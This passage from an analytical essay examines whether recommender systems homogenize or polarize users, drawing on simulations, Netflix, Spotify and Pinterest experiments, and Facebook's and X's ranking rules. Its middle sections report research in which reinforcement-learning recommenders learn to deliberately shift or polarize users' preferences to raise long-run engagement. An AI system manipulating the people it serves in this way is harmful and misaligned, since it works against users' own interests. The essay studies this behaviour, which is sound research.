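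They call her interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. The degeneracy is weak if her interests keep reaching new extremes but may come back in between, and strong if they move away for good. Weak degeneracy requires only, roughly, that there is a level above which her interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that the average push outward doesn't fade at the extremes. Under these conditions, the recommender system affects only how fast her interests degenerate. Even random recommendations eventually produce degeneracy if the same items keep coming back.

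In their simulation, the systems showed five items in each of 5,000 rounds. All except the random one soon narrowed to a few items that strongly reinforced themselves. A system that was given the user's exact interests and always showed her favourites narrowed faster than those that had to find her interests by experimenting. A steady supply of new items can prevent degeneracy, because the system can then limit how often it shows any one item.

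This result is about one person's interests, and it doesn't imply homogenization. The interests of two people who start with similar tastes could narrow to different items, making the two less alike.

### Simulated communities

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared each round, and each user chose one item they had not chosen before, based on the order of the recommendations and a fairly accurate sense of what they would like. Four of the recommendation systems ranked items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends had chosen, or by matrix factorization, which infers a few hidden dimensions of taste from all users' choices. For comparison, a fifth system ranked items at random, and a sixth ranked them by each user's true preferences, which no real system has access to.

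To measure how alike two users were, the researchers divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two people each chose ten items and five were the same, their similarity is 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the researchers compared the overlap under each system with the overlap under the ideal one. When they trained each system only once, users became slightly too similar but soon returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the systems every round, all four realistic systems made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the excess kept growing with no matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Ranking by popularity made random pairs of users most alike, and ranking by attributes had the smallest effect. Since users' tastes never changed, this homogenization came entirely from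 what the systems displayed.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used real purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. After six months of real data, it simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommender system every month. For each purchase, a shopper chose either from a list of 20 recommendations or independently. The chance of using the list, called the adoption rate, ranged from 0 to 100% across runs. Shoppers who chose independently picked from a set of 40% bestsellers, 40% things they had bought before and 20% things new to them.

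At higher adoption rates, each shopper's purchases were spread more evenly, but with most algorithms total purchases were concentrated on fewer products. The researchers measured both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items have equal shares and close to 1 when one item has nearly everything. From no adoption to full adoption, the average coefficient for individuals fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm, while the coefficient for the whole group rose by as much as 28%.

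*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how each person's consumption can become more varied while the group's becomes less varied. Four people each consume a different item (A, B, C or D) until a recommender system leads all of them to consume A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes only two different items instead of four.

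The measure of individual diversity in the Amazon simulation is narrower than it sounds, because the coefficient covers only items the shopper has already bought. Someone who has bought coffee eight times and soap twice scores 0.3. Someone who has bought each five times scores 0 and so counts as more diverse, although both shoppers have bought the same two items.

Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the algorithm. LightGCN, which works from the network linking shoppers to products, raised the average similarity between shoppers by up to 110%. At full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular items. MultiVAE, a neural network, also raised similarity sharply. ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to occur together with a shopper's earlier purchases, lowered it. NeuMF, another neural network and the most accurate of the systems tested, lowered it by up to 33%, so homogenization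 does not simply follow from accurate prediction.

The follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), tested eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening histories from the music site Last.fm. On the Amazon data, three of them (SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2) more than doubled the similarity between users as adoption rose from zero to full. On Last.fm, where listeners could choose from over 9,000 artists, the largest increase was about 15%, and ItemKNN slightly reduced similarity. The same algorithm can therefore homogenize consumption much more in one market than in another.

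The follow-up also casts doubt on the rise in individual diversity. At the end of the two years, shoppers who used recommendations more had spread their purchases more evenly than those who used them less. But purchases became less even over that period at every adoption rate, including zero. Recommendations cannot explain the decline at zero adoption, and a more likely cause is that the simulated shoppers choose mostly from bestsellers and their own past purchases, which is itself a feedback loop. The measure may also contribute, because it treats a history in which each item was bought once as perfectly even, and repeat purchases can only make it less even.

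All these results depend on what the simulations assume about users. In Jiang and colleagues' model, liking can grow without limit, and the 2025 Amazon simulation leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the wish for something new. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) proves that homogenization is inevitable, but in a model where people respond best to what already suits them and their tastes then move towards it. The proof also applies only to users who already lean strongly enough towards the same category of item. Convergence is hardly surprising under those assumptions, but people who get bored, like the reader who tires of sports stories, might not converge.

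### What happened on real services

Holtz and colleagues analysed an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, one group was offered podcasts chosen to suit each person's taste in music, and the other was offered those most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. Personalized recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who played any podcasts, the categories each person listened to were on average 11.5% less diverse with personalized recommendations. (This comparison is not strictly causal, because the recommendations also affected who listened at all.) Diversity across the whole group rose by 6%. Individuals' listening therefore became narrower and less alike, the reverse of the Amazon simulation's end point.

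An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on an online shop produced results closer to the simulation's. Holtz and colleagues report that recommendations there left individual diversity unchanged or somewhat higher but reduced diversity across customers as a whole. The two experiments used different measures, algorithms and products, and Spotify's comparison group also received recommendations, which were based on popularity. Recommending popular items easily makes people's consumption more alike, so almost any personalization would look diverse by comparison.

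The largest experiment comes from Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of its recommender system among 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the system as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement engineers released. The researchers, all Netflix employees during the project, measured concentration by squaring each title's share of plays and adding the squares. For example, four titles with equal shares score 0.25, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.52. The improvements lowered the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and of plays by 1.2%. They moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little change for obscure ones.

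The researchers attribute this to the amount of data on each film. A weaker system cannot predict who would enjoy a moderately popular film, so it recommends hits instead. A better system needs less data to identify the film's audience. Very obscure films still have too little data for either system.

Observational studies suggest that consumption narrows in some places, but they do not show a consistent general trend. Jiang and colleagues cite research on the film site MovieLens in which the site recommended, and users chose, a narrower range of films over time. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100 million Spotify users and found that people listened to less varied music when algorithms chose it than when they chose for themselves. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that recommendations by algorithms and by human editors could have opposite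 effects on diversity, depending on the type of listener.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of retraining. Spotify did not update its recommendations during the experiment, and Netflix compared a better system with a worse one, both built on years of data that earlier systems had shaped. A direct test would start two groups with the same algorithm, then retrain one group's copy on that group's own clicks and the other's on clicks from randomly chosen displays. Without such a test, we know only that the retraining loop can homogenize consumption in simulations, and that better recommendations can outweigh any such tendency in experiments.

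### Items compete for places, but concentration does not

The first three of the four questions have fairly clear answers for items. Items vary, they compete for a limited number of places, and a ranking rule that favours predicted clicks keeps those that draw clicks. If a headline with a riddle stays near the top because it draws more clicks than a plain one, the riddle can have the function of drawing clicks, at least on Garson's theory, which doesn't require copying.

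But success alone doesn't show that this happened. When two equally good items end up with 80% and 20% of the clicks in the urn, no feature of the winner explains its lead. Biologists call the corresponding process genetic drift, in which one variant replaces another by chance. Luck and selection can both leave one item far ahead, so researchers can't tell them apart from a log of clicks. They could do so by running the loop many times from the same start. An item selected for its headline would usually win again, unlike one that was just lucky.

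Retraining also selects among the model's settings, but for a different effect, since ordinary training keeps those that best predict the recorded clicks. A setting that would bring in more clicks in future has no advantage unless it also predicts past clicks better or engineers design the training to reward it.

Concentration fails on the fourth question. It describes how clicks are distributed over all the items, just as the 1% share of female mimics describes a whole population of ruffs. There is only one public, with one history, so the loop doesn't try out a concentrated public and an unconcentrated one and keep whichever clicks more. The concentration is the sum of many separate contests between items, some of them decided by luck. An item's lead can sustain itself through the exposure it brings, but that isn't enough, since a stick pinned by its own backwash also keeps itself in place.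 Similarity between users fails too, because no step in retraining compares it with anything.

The urn also shows that concentration can arise without raising engagement. Each round brings exactly one click, whether the clicks are spread evenly across the items or nearly all go to one. Concentration in the urn therefore produces no extra engagement that could explain it.

### Does homogenization help or harm engagement?

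On Netflix, less concentration went with slightly more engagement. The group with the improved system watched for 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated larger changes with a statistical model of two million Netflix users. They predicted that replacing the current system with a popularity ranking would raise concentration by 42.5% and cut engagement by 12%, while going back to matrix factorization would raise concentration by 37.5% and cut engagement by 4%. The model did well when the researchers checked it against an experiment that changed which titles people saw.

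Diversity itself doesn't seem to bring in viewers. In the same model, random recommendations would lower concentration by 2.5% but cut engagement by 16%, more than either of the other replacements. Engagement seems to depend on whether people see something they want to watch. Good matching happens to spread viewing out because people want different things.

Narrowing what each person consumes could gain a company streams in the short term but lose it subscribers later. Spotify's personalized podcast recommendations increased streams but also narrowed users' listening. Anderson and colleagues found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to become paying subscribers, although this may be because keen music fans are both more adventurous and more loyal.

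If homogenization lowers engagement, as the Netflix results suggest concentration does, the functional explanation fails Elster's first condition on that service. Netflix would have concentrated viewing despite the loss of engagement, as a by-product of systems with too little information about most titles. Its engineers would also reduce the concentration whenever they improved those systems, even if none of them cared about diversity.

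Homogenization might raise engagement on another service, if people there enjoyed a series more when their friends were watching it too. The series' popularity would then draw viewers, who would keep it popular, and this could satisfy the feedback condition. But homogenization would still have no function of its own, because retraining would favour the series only because people played it. Retraining would equally favour a hundred different series, each with a small, devoted audience, if people played those more.

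## Training that rewards a system for changing its users

A recommender system can get better results either by predicting more accurately what people want or by changing people so that they become easier to predict or please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, because the system's outputs change the mix of inputs it later receives.

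A news feed can change its own data in two ways. If it shows inflammatory articles, moderate readers may leave, and those who remain may be easier to predict even though none of them has changed. The articles may also change individual readers' interests. Neither effect is bad in itself. A collision alarm changes its own data whenever it works as intended and a driver brakes in time.

Systems can also change users by accident. In Jiang and colleagues' model, even random recommendations eventually pushed a user's interests to extremes. A tendency to polarize users has engagement as its selected effect only if training favours the tendency because of how it changes what users do later. Whether training can do that depends on what it rewards.

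### The next click and the long run

Ordinary training for the next click uses a log of past displays. For each display *i*, the log holds a description xᵢ of the user, the post and the circumstances, and a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The model turns the description into a probability of a click, p(xᵢ), and training adjusts the model's settings to minimize

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

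If the user clicked and the model had predicted a 90% chance of a click, that display adds 0.11 to the total. If the model had predicted a 10% chance, the display adds 2.30. Each display counts separately, and its contribution doesn't depend on what the user did afterwards.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to show in each situation. When engineers use it for long-run engagement, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

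r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

Here rₜ is the engagement at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later engagement counts. If γ is 0, only the present step counts.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the posts she likes. A provocative post has only a 10% chance of a click, but it leaves her so worked up that she clicks on 40% of the posts after it. Over ten posts, with the discount factor γ at 0.9, showing her only posts she likes yields 1.95 expected discounted clicks, while opening with the provocative post yields 2.31. With γ at 0, only the first post counts, so the provocative post yields 0.10 and a post she likes yields 0.30. Opening with the provocative post yields more only when γ is above about 0.67.

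Q-learning, a common method, can find such a plan by trial and error. It estimates all the reward that will follow each possible recommendation in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the new situation. Later clicks therefore raise the estimate for recommending the provocative post, even if hardly anyone clicks on the post itself.

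In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that this difference decides whether a system has goals. He compares AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, with a program that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, which gave it the correct label for each photograph, and its answers did not affect which photograph came next. The game-playing program's only feedback is the change in its score, and each move affects the next screen, so it has to learn which moves lead to screens where it can score.

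A next-click recommender's outputs affect its later inputs, because people react to what it shows them, but by Butlin's argument it still cannot learn to exploit this effect. The same would have been true of AlexNet if its answers had affected which pictures came next, because its training would still have compared each answer only with the correct one for that picture.

Butlin also holds that learning from feedback can give functions to parts of a system, much as natural selection does. By his account, the settings of a next-click model could have the function of predicting clicks, but not of changing what users do later.

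### Short-sighted learners under longer selection

Krueger and colleagues showed that engineers can unintentionally make training sensitive to later effects. They built two very simple tests in which a learner could accept a lower score now to make it easier to score well later.

In one example, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best guess for both is zero. Guessing more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the average loss in that round, but it makes the first number exactly zero, and so perfectly predictable, in the next round.

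In the other, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In any round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 per round, while always cooperating averages 0. The researchers set γ to 0, so the learner should have defected.

Under ordinary training, learners in both tests almost never sacrificed present score for future score. The researchers then added an outer process called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At set intervals, it scores them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly alters how fast they learn. With large populations, learners often made the sacrifice. Each learner's own training still pushed it away from doing so, but the learners that happened to sacrifice more scored higher,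 and the outer process copied them. Biologists think selection between groups can sometimes override selection between individuals in a similar way.

Cooperation spread even when the outer process scored the learners after every round, apparently because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too and is receiving the benefit. A similar correlation can lead a single learner to cooperate, so setting γ to 0 does not guarantee a short-sighted system. In three of five runs with γ at 0 and no outer process, Q-learning settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time.

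Krueger and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case, a news site with several types of reader. Showing one type of reader an article on a topic made that type more interested in the topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender system was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. They ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training, using 20 learners scored on accuracy, and 20 times without it. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left.

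Some of this change would have happened anyway, since the researchers built it into the simulation. But comparing learners of equal accuracy gives evidence that population-based training also favoured it. Learners trained this way changed their users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could benefit from changing their users.

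The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the future easier then helps whichever rival comes next and gains no advantage. Swapping reduced the behaviour to near its ordinary level in most of the simple tests, though small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation. A platform that tried it would also need groups of users who do not influence one another, which is hard to arrange on a social network. The problem may extend beyond population-based training, since a company that tests versions of its product and keeps the winner also runs an outer selection process.

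### Simulations of long-run training

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study a system that explicitly optimizes long-run reward. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records for them are identical, but Alice would be more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Users' opinions therefore affect clicks without appearing in the records, and recommendations can change those opinions. User tampering occurs when a system learns to change users' opinions to increase later reward.

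Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a counterfactual test to tell user tampering from accidental influence. The test compares the real policy with the one the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on what users want. If the two policies would make different choices in at least one situation, the real policy exploits user tampering.

Their simulation showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing ones. Seeing articles from the opposing side gradually raised a user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. This rule simplifies the result of a field experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

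Q-learning produced a three-stage policy for left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, the policy showed centrist and left-wing articles, which identified the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on. For the rest of the session, it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. For right-wing users, the policy followed the same stages with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom it could not usefully polarize, mostly got what they already liked. Repeated training runs led to nearly the same policy, as one would expect from selection rather than luck.

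A simpler policy earned similar rewards by choosing articles at random for the first ten steps and then staying with the best source. About three of those ten articles would come from the opposing side, so the simpler policy also polarized users somewhat, and comparing the two policies doesn't show how much of the reward came from tampering. The simulated users had no feelings about their opponents, so their polarization was not affective.

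In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared long-run training with short-sighted training. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a system could serve them better there. Users also drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

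The policy trained on long-run reward got engagement of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted policy, and moved users' tastes much further from where they began. But the items users chose under the long-run policy were worth −0.08 by their original tastes, against 1.99 under the short-sighted one. The short-sighted policy moved users in the same direction, but only as a side effect of serving their current tastes.

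Carroll and colleagues then trained a long-run policy, also rewarding it for recommending items that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. This policy shifted users' tastes much less and raised the value of the items, judged by users' original tastes, to 6.21. Engagement fell to 5.28. The researchers call this drop slight, but it is almost 30% and leaves engagement below that of the short-sighted policy. A company that depends on engagement would have a strong reason to reject the new policy.

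These results are old and come from invented settings, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results establish that long-run training can favour changing users. Whether it does so on a platform depends on how the platform trains its system and how real people respond.

### What platforms now reward

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, report that modern recommender systems typically predict engagement and show the items with the highest scores. They describe reinforcement learning as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Reports from Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou show that some large platforms use it, but a system described as reinforcement learning is not necessarily rewarded for later engagement.

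Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that proposes 512 videos for a user. Another model scores each video, and training makes the system more likely to propose those with above-average scores. This is reinforcement learning, but each score concerns one video, so a video gets no credit for what the user does after later videos. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning to improve the next recommendation, with rewards from a fixed model. Butlin excludes similar one-step problems from his account of agency, because doing well at them does not depend on how one output changes the next input.

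Other systems optimize over a longer period. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Pinterest to maximize discounted reward over a whole session. In a live test on a video platform, it raised the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. To avoid experimenting on real users, they trained it on simulated ones, whose responses came from an existing next-click model. This limits what the policy can learn about changing people, because the simulated user's recent history changes during a session but the summary of her general interests stays fixed. The policy could learn that one kind of video puts people in the mood for another, but not that months of angry videos make them hostile.

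Kuaishou has tried a much longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method that rewards the lasting value of a user's relationship with an author. In a two-month test on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed, viewing time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a platform of that size, even these small increases represent many people.

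Pinterest usually takes a more indirect approach. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) define the ideal objective as a discounted sum of whether the user comes back. They replace it with actions they can observe sooner, such as saves and downloads later in the same session, giving less credit to those further from the original recommendation. Ordinary supervised models learn to predict these rewards, and the predictions help determine the ranking. Rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, and Pinterest has deployed the approach on its home feed, related items, search and notifications. In an earlier test with about 12 million users per group, reported in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest trained the ranking on whether people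 returned to items they had saved.

Supervised learning can closely resemble reinforcement learning. Butlin describes a simple kind of reinforcement learning called Monte Carlo control, which records the total reward that followed each choice, averages the records, favours the choices with the highest averages, and repeats. A platform does something very similar when it predicts the rest of a session, ranks by that prediction and retrains on the results. So the name of the algorithm matters less than whether the label includes what happened later.

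One of Pinterest's rewards favours a change in users by doubling the weight of training examples in which someone engages with an item unlike any of their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who pursued two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Staff chose this reward because they expect broader interests to keep people coming back. A system trained for long-run engagement can therefore be rewarded for broadening users' interests as well as for narrowing them, depending on which keeps people on the platform.

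*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, shows how a real recommender system can prolong a change in behaviour that it did not start. A platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The system learned from what users did during the campaign and adjusted their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Because the campaign started the change, its persistence is not evidence that training had selected a policy for its ability to change people.

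### Where the function would lie

Long-run training is the clearest way a tendency to polarize users could have engagement as its selected effect. In population-based training, different learners compete for places and the winners are copied, so the process meets even Millikan's requirement of copying. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single policy, but its choices still compete, because showing one item means not showing another. Training strengthens the choices that were rewarded, as with Garson's caged animal.

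Training keeps behavior that earns reward. If a policy shows divisive posts because polarizing earlier users made them click more later, its tendency to polarize has the function of raising engagement. If it shows those posts only because they get clicks immediately, the polarization is a by-product. The two policies could leave the public equally divided, so we cannot tell them apart by measuring how divided people are. Kasirzadeh and Evans's counterfactual test can distinguish them, because only the first policy would change if recommendations had no effect on what users want.

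Even then, the function would belong to the policy. Population-based training overwrites a losing learner's settings with the winner's, but it does not replace the learner's users with more polarized ones. On Millikan's theory, the polarized users might inherit a derived function, since the policy would perform its own function by polarizing them. But that derived function would come entirely from the policy's history.

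The tests at Pinterest and Kuaishou measured outcomes such as viewing time, saves and return visits, but not how users feel about the other party. To look for a polarizing function, a company could train two policies on the same records, one for the next click and one for long-run engagement, and assign them at random to whole towns for several months. Surveys would measure users' hostility toward the other party. A larger rise under the long-run policy would be worrying but not decisive, since a policy that keeps people online longer may expose them to more politics of every kind.

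The company would then need a third policy, trained for long-run engagement on simulated users who respond like real ones except that recommendations cannot make them more hostile. If this policy recommended far fewer divisive posts than one trained on the unaltered simulation, that would show that training had favoured those posts because they make users more hostile, which increases engagement. The simulation would have to capture how hostility builds up over months, which RecoMind's does not. Real users would also have to show the same pattern, with the long-run policy losing clicks at first and recovering them later from people it had made more hostile.

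## Product tests and competition between platforms

Training can adjust a model's settings automatically, but people decide what the training rewards and how the ranking rule weighs the model's predictions. At large platforms, they usually decide by running product tests, or A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions of a product. These tests are the main step in the slow loop.

### From proposal to launch

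A test begins when an employee proposes a change, such as a higher weight for predicted comments. Software randomly assigns users to two groups, one that keeps the current rule and one that gets the new one. After some days or weeks, analysts compare the groups on metrics such as comments, daily visitors and sessions (the times someone opens the app). Managers then either drop the new rule or launch it for everyone, in which case the next proposal has to outperform it.

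Tests detect large effects more reliably than small ones. Suppose each group in a test has a million people who average 10 sessions a week, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of about 0.014 sessions. If a new rule adds 0.2 sessions, the analysts will almost certainly see it. If it adds only 0.01, the better rule will come out ahead about three times in four, so many launches will depend on chance.

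Product testing is real selection when the effects are large enough. Ranking rules vary, they compete because only one can be the default, and the company uses metrics to choose between them. This is all Garson's theory requires. The process also meets Millikan's conditions, because the company gives everyone a copy of the rule that did well in the test group. A feature of a ranking rule can therefore have the function of raising whichever metric led the company to launch the rule. But managers may look at several metrics, or overrule them all for legal or political reasons, so we need evidence about why the company launched each rule.

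The process can still be selection even though people run it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa treat intentional design mainly as a source of variation. A designer's intentions explain why a variant exists but may not explain why it lasts. One of their examples is the bicycle's air tyre, which its makers designed to reduce vibration and later promoted for its speed. Staff can similarly propose a ranking rule for one reason and keep it for another.

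### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that Facebook would favour posts that spark "conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mosseri was then head of the News Feed, Facebook's main feed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said contact with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected time on the site to fall.

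Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company scored "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) with points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

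The weights came partly from experiments. According to a CNN report on the website of KVIA, a Texas television station, Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of response. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (words or pieces of words), whether it was furious or kind.

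In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook under the new rule, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. Facebook kept the rule. If it did so because of the results for comments and daily users, the rule's function was to produce interaction and daily visits, not to keep people scrolling or to please them.

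Company researchers also found that the rule had made posts on Facebook angrier. Misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the rule weighted heavily. These findings are good evidence that the rule spread angry material, but they leave open whether the anger produced the extra comments and visits.

One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

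Stepanov's memo is the clearest evidence that a calmer rule could replace the existing one only if it produced about as much interaction. That requirement later loosened. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, explained that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*, Facebook eventually removed these incentives from political content and weakened them for everything else.

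### Angry faces and posts "bad for the world"

Facebook's treatment of the angry emoji shows how a feature can survive without proving useful. Every emoji reaction, including the angry face, had five times the weight of a like. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that one employee had asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that staff proposed reducing the weight of reactions that year but dropped the idea at the last moment. In 2020, Facebook reduced the weight to one and a half times that of a like.

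When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, but their activity did not change. By then, the weight was apparently no longer increasing activity. It may have lasted, like the green in Sober's toy, because Facebook gave all the reactions the same weight and the others were useful. It may also have helped at first, and Facebook then kept it out of habit.

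*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes an experiment called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

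In the second version, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in the feed, sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change. The company seems to have decided how much bad material to remove by testing how much it could remove without reducing use. However, users might well call a crime report or a quack cure "bad for the world", so the label is not equivalent to "divisive".

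A test can also mislead when demoting posts doesn't reduce sessions, because the demotion may not have moved any posts down. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top anyway. The test of the angry face has less of this problem, because it did change what users saw.

A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. In at least one case, the reported reasons for a decision did not involve engagement. Engineers had built a detector for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract floods of hateful comments. Two people familiar with the discussions said that Facebook limited it to groups because applying it to pages would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the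 executive in charge, said that the detector could have punished publishers unfairly for their followers' comments.

### A ranking rule that changes every few weeks

Outsiders can now see X's ranking rule change, but they see little of the results behind each change. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, notes that some settings in the August code, including those for a boost to little-known authors, depend on a user's experimental group. In that code, a predicted tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2. Mick, a user who follows the releases, lists four later values in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*: −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72.

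The first two changes were steps of exactly 10%, and the last was a step of 5%. It looks as if someone was adjusting the penalty and checking the results, although round numbers don't prove that X ran a test each time. Mick presents the changes as a growing penalty, but it has shrunk relative to a like, from 86 times the weight to 79 times, because the weight of a like has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708.

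The code also contains rules that X has not switched on. One, which JOPR describes, would score each post against the average of its batch. Another would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post gets more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this a measure of "negativity". X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and says in its description that predicted replies to these posts no longer count. Mick could not confirm from the public code that this change is in force.

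Outsiders can now supply variants too. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in the report quoted by Slashdot that engineers would consider code from the public. X would still choose what to launch, and outsiders can't tell from a published weight which metric the company used to justify it.

Some changes in a feed are unintended. According to MediaPost's *X* (2026), X fixed a fault in July that may have filled people's feeds with accounts they did not follow and made the app more volatile. If hostility rose as a result, it had no function, even if it also raised engagement for a while, because nobody had kept the fault for its effects.

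### Was the divisive content doing the work?

A company could find out what a ranking rule does by testing it, as in this invented example. Under rule A, people open the app an average of 10 times a week, and 10% of the posts they see are divisive. Rule B gives more weight to predicted comments. In a test, rule B raises the average to 10.2 times a week, a 2% increase, and the share of divisive posts to 14%. The company launches rule B because people open the app more often. If nobody measured divisive posts, the company doesn't know that their share rose.

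The company then tests rule C, which keeps B's change but removes the extra divisive posts, returning their share to 10%. If people under rule C still open the app 10.2 times, the extra divisiveness was a by-product. If they open it 10 times, rule B beat rule A because it showed people more divisive posts, and this tendency has the function of making people open the app more often, whether or not the staff knew. If they open it 10.1 times, divisiveness accounts for half the gain.

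One weakness of the comparison is that the posts rule C removes may be fresher or funnier than their replacements, and sessions could fall for that reason. The company could check this with a rule D, which removes an equal number of posts that are not divisive but that the model expects to draw as many comments. If sessions fall as much under D as under C, people missed the posts removed under C because they were lively, not because they were divisive.

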